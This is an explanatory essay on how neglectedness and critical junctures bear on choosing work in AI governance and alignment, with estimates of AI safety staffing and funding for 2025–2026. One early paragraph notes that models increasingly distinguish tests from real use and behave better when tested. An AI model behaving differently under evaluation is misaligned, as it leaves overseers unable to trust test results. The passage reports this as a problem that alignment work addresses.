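# Neglected Work and Critical Junctures in the Transition to Advanced AI

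## What do "neglected" and "critical juncture" mean?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers, officials and company staff who want its arrival to go well face more problems than they can take on, and two ideas shape much of the debate about which ones they should work on. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem. A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are much more likely than usual to shape outcomes for a long time. The first idea comes from charity evaluation and the second from comparative politics, which compares how countries and their institutions develop.

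### Advanced AI, AI governance and AI alignment

"Advanced AI" has no standard threshold. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) used the term for systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2020. The leading systems of 2026 surely meet that description. Human ability is a better measure for questions about a transition, because it gives the transition an end point, though a blurry one. Two related terms describe systems already in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for AI that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or operating a computer. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses "frontier AI" for the most capable models of the day and the agents and robots that developers build on them. That definition sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so what counts as frontier AI changes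 as the technology does.

AI governance is work on the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that determine how AI is built and used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. People do governance work when they draft a clause on what a company must do before it releases a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Officials also do governance work when they decide whether to make that clause compulsory. Most such commitments are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

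AI alignment is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it once was. An engineer who works out why a model behaves better in tests, and changes its training until the difference disappears, is doing alignment work. Developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a reason to cut corners on safety, and as Dafoe points out, managing that competition through governance lowers the burden on engineers. Better technical means of checking what a rival is building could, in turn, make an international agreement easier to reach.

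### What neglectedness counts

Neglectedness is usually defined by the resources going towards a problem. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines it as the number of people or dollars now going towards solving the problem. The problem's severity is a separate measure, importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale and defines as how much better the world would be without the problem.

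The more important of two problems can also be the less neglected. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about a hundred times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Cancer is the more important problem measured by deaths, but tuberculosis is much more neglected, since cancer research gets about twelve times as much money per death.

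A subject can get wide public attention while hardly anyone is paid to work on it. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky separated three things that people conflate when they call a policy area crowded: the attention it gets, the money interest groups spend on it, and the money philanthropists spend on it. An area may also have plenty of academic research and almost no think-tank work. AI governance is similarly uneven. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in safety evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. These findings measure preparedness rather than staff or spending, so they do not establish neglect, but they are a reason not to treat a busy policy scene as evidence that people are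 working on every part of the problem.

Even a simple count requires decisions about what to include. Few research institutes work directly on the causes of ageing, but much ordinary biomedical research contributes indirectly. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort, usually leaves it out of the neglectedness score, and corrects for it when judging how easily extra work would solve the problem. Similarly, an engineer who makes a chatbot more reliable because customers demand it may be helping alignment without meaning to, and a headcount that omits such people will make the field look more neglected than it is.

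How pressing a cause looks also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. "Malaria" will tend to look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is one of the most promising parts of the larger problem, and anyone who wants a cause to score well can redraw its boundaries. Low spending is a good sign only if other people stay away for bad reasons, such as giving little weight to future generations. They may instead have looked and found nothing useful to do. Dafoe's description of AI governance in 2020 as "relatively neglected" therefore leaves open which work counts as AI governance and why so few people were doing it.

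Neglectedness entered this discussion as part of the ITN framework, which compares problems by importance, tractability (how far extra effort would solve them) and neglectedness. The framework originated with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed that a funder list all the causes it might support and choose among them by potential impact and by how much other philanthropists underinvest in them. A year later, in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) asked of each cause what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. By 2014 these questions had become importance, tractability and crowdedness. GiveWell Labs, the project behind these posts, became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. According to EA Forum's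 *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, with factors that multiply to give the good done per extra person or dollar, and 80,000 Hours adopted it. Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance than it originally did, and will fund work in a crowded area if the stakes are high enough.

### Critical junctures and path dependence

Suppose a town has bought farmland to expand onto and must choose a street plan. For a few months, the council can choose a grid, a ring road or winding lanes, and can move a street by redrawing a line. Once sewers and houses are built, moving a street would require demolishing houses. Those few months are a critical juncture. The council's vote on the plan is a decision point, which is a particular choice with an identifiable decision-maker. One juncture may include several decision points, such as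 where to put the bridge and how wide to make the main road.

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) gives the standard definition: relatively short periods in which there is a substantially heightened probability that people's choices will affect the outcome. The period must be short relative to the process it sets off, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome observed a century later but not for one observed the following year. The probability must be higher than it was before the period and higher than it is afterwards. In ordinary times, economic, cultural and organisational constraints leave leaders little room. During a juncture those constraints loosen, leaders have more feasible options, and the option they pick narrows what their successors can do.

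A period can be critical for one institution and ordinary for another, as when a country's party system is unsettled but its constitution is not. Anyone who claims that AI is at a critical juncture therefore needs to say what it is critical for. A critical juncture also doesn't have to end in change. If the council seriously considers scrapping an old plan and then keeps it, the episode still counts, provided the alternative had a real chance. Capoccia and Kelemen insist on counting such cases because a historian who studies only the occasions when things changed will misjudge what caused the change. Capoccia's work on Europe between the wars covers democracies that survived their crises as well as those that collapsed.

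Choices last because of path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) found that the term was used both loosely, to mean that history matters, and more strictly, to mean that each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely because switching becomes harder. Pierson adopted the strict sense, which economists call increasing returns.

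The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the share of red rises from a half to two thirds, and so does the chance that the next draw is red. By the hundredth draw the urn holds 101 balls, and one more shifts the share by less than one percentage point, so early draws affect the final mixture more than later ones. The urn could settle on almost any mixture, from nearly all red to nearly all black, and nobody can predict which. Few institutions behave this neatly, and Pierson notes that many social processes probably have only a couple of stable end states, but timing matters for them too.

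How large an effect is and how long it lasts are separate questions. Paris adopted a keep-right rule for traffic in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and elsewhere. Drivers there still keep right, though keeping left would have served them about as well. A sharp rise in oil prices, by contrast, can hurt a whole economy, but it also prompts people to save energy and look for other supplies, which brings the price back down. The choices that deserve the most care have effects that are both large and lasting, and size and duration each need their own evidence.

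The traffic rule also shows why it matters whether identifiable people make the decision. Economists had used the example to show how small chance events can settle a convention, with drivers drifting to one side of the road until everyone does the same. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that political authorities imposed the rule in much of Europe. They argue that political junctures usually depend on what powerful people decide, which is why it makes sense to look for decision points within them.

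In a tipping point, a cause builds up slowly and makes the outcome steadily more likely, until the pressure crosses a threshold and change comes fast. Unlike a critical juncture, it involves no short period in which choices carry unusual weight. The distinction matters for AI because some writers, including Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, expect harm to accumulate gradually as people lose influence over the economy, culture and politics. If they are right, a search for critical junctures could miss most of the danger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenarios leave out organised opposition and social conflict, which could make the path branch or reverse. Critical junctures exist only to the extent that people can choose how to respond to a technology. Jedlička describes that choice with an image borrowed from the book *War and Technology*,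 in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

### Why the two ideas go together

Now suppose the town employs one planner. Hiring a second doubles the hours spent on the street plan, and the second planner may well catch a mistake that the first had no time to notice. A fiftieth planner would add little. The second planner's value also depends on when they start. Someone who starts before the vote can still change where the main road goes, while someone equally able who starts ten years later can change only small details, such as where the parking signs stand.

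Neglectedness helps determine how much one more worker adds, and junctures help determine when and where that work can still change the result. Either idea is misleading on its own. The town's park benches may be neglected, but they can wait because anyone can mend them next year. And if fifty planners are already working on the street plan, the fact that the vote will matter for a century is a weak reason to join them.

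The older literatures already partly agree on this point. Pierson, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, notes that a given subsidy to a technology is more likely to change which technology wins if it comes early. Karnofsky counted a "window of opportunity", when change is unusually feasible, as part of what makes a cause tractable. In the ITN framework, then, a juncture is a temporary rise in tractability, which can end even if too few people have worked on the problem.

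The time when work can make the most difference is often the time when people know least about what to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policy version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave their societies vulnerable if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Dafoe's answer is to focus more on preparing people than on making plans. At some point a chief executive, a general or a head of state will make an important decision, and research done beforehand is useful if it produces things that help that person decide well, such as technical solutions, a shared view of the risks, or advisers with expertise and credibility. Dafoe guessed that around 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in these assets rather than in the written findings. He had no data for this figure, and his own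 work was building up the field, but the historical case that goes with it is good.

H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped physicists such as Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need some form of international control. When governments tried to agree on control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that no one could have planned for three decades earlier. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical skill of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. It is hard to know whether an agreement was ever achievable. If it was, those two years were a critical juncture at which governments narrowly failed to agree, and the people who could affect the outcome were those who already understood the subject and were trusted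 by people in power.

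## How does neglectedness affect the value of extra work?

The town's fiftieth planner adds less than its second, but how much less depends on how quickly the useful work runs out. Someone choosing a job or a grant needs to consider marginal value, which is the good that one more unit of work or money would do given what people already spend. Nobody can observe the marginal value of an AI governance researcher directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three quantities that are easier to estimate.

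### The formula

Good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person).

The good done per extra person is the product of three factors: importance (good done / % of the problem solved), tractability (% of the problem solved / % increase in resources) and neglectedness (% increase in resources / extra person). When the factors are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel. 80,000 Hours judges tractability by asking what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve. A doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

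You can measure how neglected a problem is just by counting the people who work on it. Governance counts usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. If R people already work on a problem, one more person increases the workforce by a fraction 1/R, which is 1% in a field of 100 and 0.2% in a field of 500.

Suppose, for illustration, that solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, and that a 1% increase in staff solves 0.1% of the problem. In a field of 100 people, one more person is a 1% increase and does 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 unit of good. In a field of 500, one more person is a 0.2% increase and, if nothing else has changed, does 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 units, one-fifth as much.

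*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the framework, objects that terms which cancel could be anything, since one could multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros and get the same answer. The objection is algebraically correct, and it means the formula can't be false. But the formula is useful if people can estimate its parts better than the whole. They can count staff and at least form a view on what doubling the staff would achieve, whereas they have no way to estimate terms involving dragons.

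### How quickly returns fall

The fivefold fall depends on the assumption that nothing else has changed. Holding the second factor at 0.1% amounts to assuming logarithmic returns, in which every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) shows why this matters. If progress X equals a × log W, where W is the work done and a is a constant reflecting how hard the problem is, then one more unit of work adds a/W, so an extra unit is worth a fifth as much when five times as much work has been done.

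The effect of extra work on marginal value depends on how progress grows with work. If progress grows with the square root of the work, W, one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1/√W, so five times the work divides marginal value by √5, or about 2.2. If progress is linear, as when people haul away a pile of rubbish, the five-hundredth worker adds as much as the hundredth.

In all these cases, marginal value is proportional to 1/R^η, where the exponent η measures how fast returns fall. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this formula by assuming that funders take the best opportunities first and that the number of opportunities rises steeply as their quality drops. Returns fall more slowly when mediocre opportunities are more plentiful. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used an exponent of 0.375 in 2021 to model donations to GiveWell's recommendations,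 though it has described logarithmic returns (an exponent of 1) as its default for grantmaking. The table applies each exponent to the invented example, always starting from a field of 100 people where one extra person does 1 unit of good.

| Returns | Exponent η | % solved per 1% more staff, at 500 FTEs | Good done by one more person, at 500 FTEs | Fall since 100 FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 times |
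| Square root | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 2.2 times |
| GiveWell model | 0.375 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.8 times |
| Linear | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none |

The 1/R term is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how much tractability rises to offset it. In the linear case, tractability rises enough to cancel the term completely. The fivefold fall therefore comes from the assumption about tractability, and we can't infer tractability from a headcount.

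Decent evidence supports logarithmic returns in mature research fields. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that they are a good first approximation wherever an area contains many different one-off problems, such as a science or a set of related policy campaigns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached the same law in 1978 after observing that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. US drug approvals follow a similar pattern, though running out of easy discoveries may be only part of the reason.

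A steady record of spending and results lets people estimate tractability. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, medical research spending grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life per decade, so each 3% increase in spending adds about 0.6 months. AI governance has no agreed measure of progress comparable to life expectancy, so people can only guess at its tractability.

Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of notable contributors is a rough proxy for progress. But AI governance is a young field, so for growth from 100 to 500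 FTEs I would put the fall in marginal value nearer to the square-root figure than the formula implies.

### Work that pays off late or all at once

Work on some problems produces almost no benefit until it is finished. For example, a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. *Against neglectedness* argues that diminishing returns hardly matter in such cases, because finishing takes a certain number of hours and each hour counts equally towards that total. An international agreement on advanced AI might be such a case, if an unsigned draft is worth little.

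Even when a problem yields no value until it is solved, the expected returns to extra work can diminish, because people seldom know how much work the solution will take. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 100–200, 200–400 or 400–800 person-years. Within that range, each doubling of effort adds the same chance of solving it, so expected returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt built models of this kind for problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor.

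The reply fails when people know something about the difficulty. The Global Priorities Project, an Oxford effort to set research priorities, gives the example of a task that includes 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. Nothing short of 1,000 can succeed, so the first few doublings are worth nothing by themselves. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes the same point about COVID-19 vaccines. Going from $1 million to $2 million could not have vaccinated billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference. For an AI agreement that needs inspectors and a working method of verification, the known costs set a similar minimum.

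Early work can also make later work more productive. Someone may have to find the best opportunities before others can pursue them, and *Against neglectedness* suggests that this groundwork may be a large factor even in fields that look saturated. Feng describes an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a plateau, and gives the example of solar power. Investment in renewable energy reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more money now makes costs fall faster and speeds up the building of grid storage.

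The solar case is weak evidence against logarithmic returns because falling costs are compatible with them. In many industries, each doubling of production cuts costs by a roughly fixed percentage, and each doubling takes twice as much production as the last. Cotton-Barratt counts these experience curves as evidence for the logarithmic law. Feng's argument is stronger on set-up costs and on standards that gain value as more people adopt them, both of which are common in governance. For example, a format for reporting AI incidents is of little use to the first company that adopts it but becomes much more useful once twenty have.

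80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at very small scales, but thinks this is more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* adds that the formula doesn't require diminishing returns. It is the chain rule from calculus, and it holds for a returns curve of any shape, including one that is flat until someone has paid the set-up costs. But without diminishing returns, we can't infer that extra work is highly valuable just because few people are working on the problem. If the curve is S-shaped, people also have to consider more than the next unit of work, because a funder who looks only at the effect of the next dollar will never pay the set-up costs.

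### When other funders have already chosen well

Suppose problem A is five times as promising as problem B, counting importance and tractability together, and both have logarithmic returns. Well-informed funders who share the same values will move people to wherever the next person does more good, until A has 500 people and B has 100. B is then five times as neglected as A, but a newcomer does the same amount of good in either. The headcounts reflect how promising each problem is, but they don't help the newcomer choose between them. If a third problem has no staff, these funders probably looked at it and found it worse than both.

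Large funders do aim for this balance within their own budgets. Open Philanthropy's *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* describes equal marginal returns across programmes as a requirement for the best overall allocation. *Against neglectedness* applies the point to business, arguing that an entrepreneur would not normally treat a large injection of cash into an industry as a reason to stay out of it.

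Society as a whole is far from the balance. *Against neglectedness* counted 76 British animal charities, and only four seemed to focus on factory farming, which the essay considers by far the most important near-term cause among them. People also differ in their values. According to 80,000 Hours, someone who cares about a problem X times as much as the average person should expect to have about X times as much impact by working on it, as judged by their own values. Companies' incentives matter too. A company earns money from a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but it captures little of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe in another country or another century. This is a better reason to expect too little work on prevention than the number of people working on it alone.

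The argument does have force inside the AI safety field, where a handful of funders share similar values and read the same research. If they put five times as much into testing models as into one area of international law, they may have a good reason. A gap in staffing is weaker evidence that extra work would be valuable when funders know more and their values are closer to those of the person choosing between areas.

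### Double counting and mismatched boundaries

An informal assessment can count neglect three times. If nobody is working on how inspectors might verify limits on AI training, an assessor might score the problem highly on neglectedness, on importance because the danger is still unaddressed, and on tractability because nobody has tried the easy ideas. Most of the case would then rest on the fact that nobody is working on the problem. Assessors can avoid this by holding the other factors fixed, asking how important the problem is compared with others that are equally neglected, and how much progress doubling the work on it would bring. The formal definitions do part of this automatically, and 80,000 Hours offers its quantitative version partly to prevent double counting.

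A subtler error remains when the factors are uncertain. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be large and hard (importance 10, tractability 1) or small and easy (importance 1, tractability 10). The product is 10 in both cases. An assessor who averages each factor first gets 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30, and overstates the value threefold. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* concedes that the factors are not independent, though it says critics exaggerate the effect, and the full correction is too unwieldy for most uses.

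Mismatched boundaries probably cause more trouble in practice. *ITN 201*, a 2025 guide to errors in these estimates, uses "improving institutional decision-making" as its example. An assessor might measure importance by how much the world would gain if major institutions made better decisions, but then count only the people who describe their work in those words. This leaves civil servants, auditors and management researchers out of R. An assessor of AI governance would make the same mistake by including every harm that better rules could prevent in the importance score, but only a few dozen specialist institutes in the headcount.

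Broad definitions can inflate a score even when people count honestly. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that if returns are logarithmic, few problems worth considering differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. Suppose doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get equally far. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable.

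*ITN 201* shows how to abuse this rule. Suppose a plan to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include 100,000 others whom nobody can reach because of a war. Importance rises a thousandfold, neglectedness barely changes, and the rule allows tractability to fall by at most a hundredfold. The plan now looks ten times better, though the money would still go to the original 100 people. According to the guide, the same danger arises with "preparing for the intelligence explosion" (rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) when the definition of success includes dividing up the resources of space ideally.

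### Using importance and tractability alone

Some critics would drop neglectedness and ask directly how much of the problem an extra person or dollar would solve. Multiplying that by the problem's importance gives the marginal value, without counting the people already working on the problem or making an assumption about returns. This method is better where good direct evidence exists. A health charity that knows how many bed nets it can distribute for another $1 million, and roughly how many deaths they would prevent, doesn't need to estimate the world's total spending on malaria.

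MacAskill and colleagues offer a related alternative called leverage. It is the progress that one more unit of work makes, divided by the average progress per unit over the whole problem. If a problem would take 10,000 person-years to solve, the average person-year solves 0.01% of it. If the next one would solve 0.05%, leverage is 5. A crowded field can have high leverage when a new technique or a sudden political opening creates easy work. If returns are linear, leverage is 1 no matter how few people work in the field.

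In AI governance, it is usually hard to estimate the value of extra work directly. Few people could say what fraction of the problem another $100,000 would solve, or recognise an implausible answer. They can more easily imagine twice as many researchers and say what the extra ones would do. Crowding also varies far more between fields than tractability is likely to. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, a ratio of more than 1,000. A rough count of the people or money already committed is therefore useful for a first comparison between very different fields, but a choice between two grants should rest on the direct estimate, however uncertain it is.

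### Which resources to count

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by current annual spending or full-time staff, but what is left to do may depend on work done years ago. Suppose 100 people have worked on a research problem for five years, producing 500 person-years of work, and the field then grows to 500 people. After one year at the new size, the total is 1,000 person-years. If returns are logarithmic in accumulated work, the value of an extra person-year has halved, whereas using headcount instead would give a fivefold fall. Accumulated work is the better measure for research that stays useful, while current staffing is better for tasks that someone has to repeat, such as testing each new model or answering each government consultation.

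The value of extra work also depends on how much work others will do later. If one person skips a piece of research today, someone else may do it in three years, so part of an early researcher's contribution is getting the result sooner. If 5,000 person-years of interchangeable work will accumulate before the outcome is settled, one more person-year adds about 1/5,000 to the final total, even if only 500 have been completed when it begins. *ITN 201* advises particular care with global problems that are gaining attention, and with work that people will automate as soon as they can. Both warnings apply to AI governance. Early work is worth more than this arithmetic implies when it steers later researchers, or when a decision is due before they arrive. 80,000 Hours has no general method for counting future effort, and recommends caution about calling any problem extremely neglected.

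A plain headcount also treats everyone as equally productive. If 400 newcomers join 100 experienced people and each newcomer does half as much, the field does as much work as 300 experienced people would, and under logarithmic returns the value of adding another experienced person falls to a third of what it was. Differences between people could be much larger than this, since 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one.

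Money and people are not interchangeable. One commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggests measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent, so that a new recruit would be worth more in a field with plenty of money but too few staff. The size of this effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. With square-root returns on effective resources, quadrupling the funding makes an extra recruit about 1.4 times as valuable, while with logarithmic returns it makes no difference.

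### What a low headcount shows

If few people work on a problem, that is a reason to look at it more closely. The reason is stronger when the headcount and the estimate of importance cover the same work. But a low headcount does not show that a newcomer would have anything useful to do.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because they had no way to attack these problems. More ordinary obstacles can also prevent extra work on a neglected problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but rejected it because they found no organisations to fund. A philanthropist might have started one, but the neglect did not create an opportunity for a donor looking for somewhere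 to give that year.

Modest differences in headcount also matter less than the formula's precision suggests. On the 80,000 Hours scale, two points represent a factor of ten, so a fivefold difference in staff comes to about 1.4 points. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call, and allows up to four points, a factor of 100, for how well a person's skills suit the work. So a lawyer choosing between AI governance and a technical field with a fifth of the staff should usually choose governance.

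## How many people and how much money go into this work?

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most widely used count, by Stephen McAleese. He put roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. Few published totals are for governance alone, because most headcounts and funders use the label "AI safety", which covers AI alignment and the parts of AI governance that deal with catastrophic risks.

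### How many people

McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, to look for organisations, and then visited their websites. He estimated the FTEs at each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its recent output, and called the final number an intuitive guess. He listed 68 active technical organisations with 620 FTEs and 45 non-technical ones with 489. The largest non-technical organisations were the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40.

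Readers objected that this counts only people at AI safety organisations, so it misses others who work on AI safety, such as university researchers who do so full-time but don't belong to any organisation on the list. Chinese research institutes are mostly missing, and so are American university centres that call their subject "responsible AI". Several readers also thought the company figures looked low: 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The count includes 50 technical FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. DSIT, the government department that runs it, reports more than 100 technical staff in its accounts for 2025–26, though some of them will have joined after the count.

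The list also includes people it shouldn't. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 each, cover similarly broad topics. Removing three quarters of the staff at all three would cut the total by about 40, which is probably far fewer than the number of people the list omits.

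The rise from 100 to 500 non-technical FTEs overstates the growth. Organisations founded before 2023 account for about 290 of the 489 FTEs counted in 2025, and some of those people were probably doing the same work in 2022 but were missed in the first count. A rise from 100 to 500 in three years implies growth of 71% a year, whereas the curve McAleese fitted to his data gives about 30%. That curve understates growth, because he assumed that each organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it was founded. The true rate is probably between the two. The fivefold rise is therefore partly a result of better record-keeping, which weakens any argument from it that extra governance work has lost most of its marginal value.

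80,000 Hours has published three estimates of how many people do this work, each with a different scope. In 2022 it estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It later estimated that a few thousand people were working on major AI risks, including people outside organisations that use the AI safety label. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives around 1,000 for alignment and control alone, where control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong.

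The last figure is more consistent with McAleese's than it seems. His 2025 data implied that more than 100 technical researchers were working in 2016, while his 2022 data had implied fewer than 50. One reader used such revisions to estimate how many people the newest list was still missing, and suggested that the true number was 50% to 100% higher. That would raise the estimate from 600 technical FTEs to between 900 and 1,200. The correction is rough, since part of the revision came from the change in how McAleese modelled past staffing.

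The newest total, about 1,400 FTEs for May 2026, is an extrapolation that the grantmaker Marcus Abramovitch made in a reply to lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), assuming exponential growth since 2022. McAleese's fitted growth rates would give closer to 1,300. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that even 1,400 was probably too low, for the same reasons that readers had given a year earlier. Extending the two growth assumptions to December 2026 gives between 1,450 and 1,700 people on McAleese's definition, and perhaps twice that on a broad one. Either assumption could be far off, because funding grew much faster in 2026 than before.

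### How much philanthropic money

Grants are better documented than staff numbers, but the records are still patchy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the grantmaking platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November, covers thirteen funders. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. The others include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI; Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, joined Tallinn in funding SFF's grants in 2026.

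| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own plan for the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; over $130m in grants nearly final in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit, across all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target; over $60m mobilised by August |
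| SFF | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates |
| Simple sum | about 570 | about 1,850 | |

The sum counts some dollars twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its money through Manifund. But excluding BlueDot and Manifund entirely would lower the 2026 total by only about $19 million, and Manifund doubts that the overlaps change the general picture.

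A bigger problem is that most of the 2026 column is planned spending. Coefficient's public database showed $287 million for 2026 in its two relevant funds by the start of November. Manifund found three large commitments missing from the database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. These bring the total to a little under $530 million, roughly half of the planned billion. The OpenAI Foundation still hadn't published a list of its grants in this area.

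The figures also depend on what counts as AI safety. Of Coefficient's $409 million in 2025, $85 million came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), a model of future giving, uses a narrower definition and starts from $220 million for all "strict AI safety" in 2025. Even if the broad total for 2026 is a few hundred million too high, it is large for the field. Manifund's grants database records $3.5 billion in AI safety funding since 2007, and $1.85 billion in one year would be more than half of that. For comparison, 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $6–10 billion a year.

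More than half of the expected total still comes from a single fortune. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz also provided $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and promised about $5 million to Lightcone Commons. If they stopped giving, the rest of the field couldn't replace the money within a year.

### Governments and companies

Governments spend much less than philanthropists on the bodies that do this work directly. DSIT allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the UK government added £120 million in October 2026, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats.

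The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's budget as $11 million. The administration asked to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027 while proposing to cut NIST's overall budget by more than a quarter, not counting projects that Congress had added. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers it too small for the tasks the government has given it. On either figure, the UK was spending at least five times as much as the US on its institute before the October increase.

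Companies fund both outside safety researchers and their own safety teams. For example, Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and the data company Mercor has set aside $5 million for safety research. AI developers almost certainly spend more on their own safety teams, but they seldom separate this spending from the rest of their research budgets. Separating it would be hard because some of the same work also improves their products.

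### How this compares with building AI

A fair comparison uses headcounts for both groups, or annual spending for both. OpenAI had roughly 3,000 employees in 2025, and McAleese counted 25 of them in technical safety and governance, or less than 1%. Even if he missed three quarters of the people doing this work, the share would be only about 3%. The 3,000 does, however, include sales staff and lawyers who don't build models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff across the leading companies and thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

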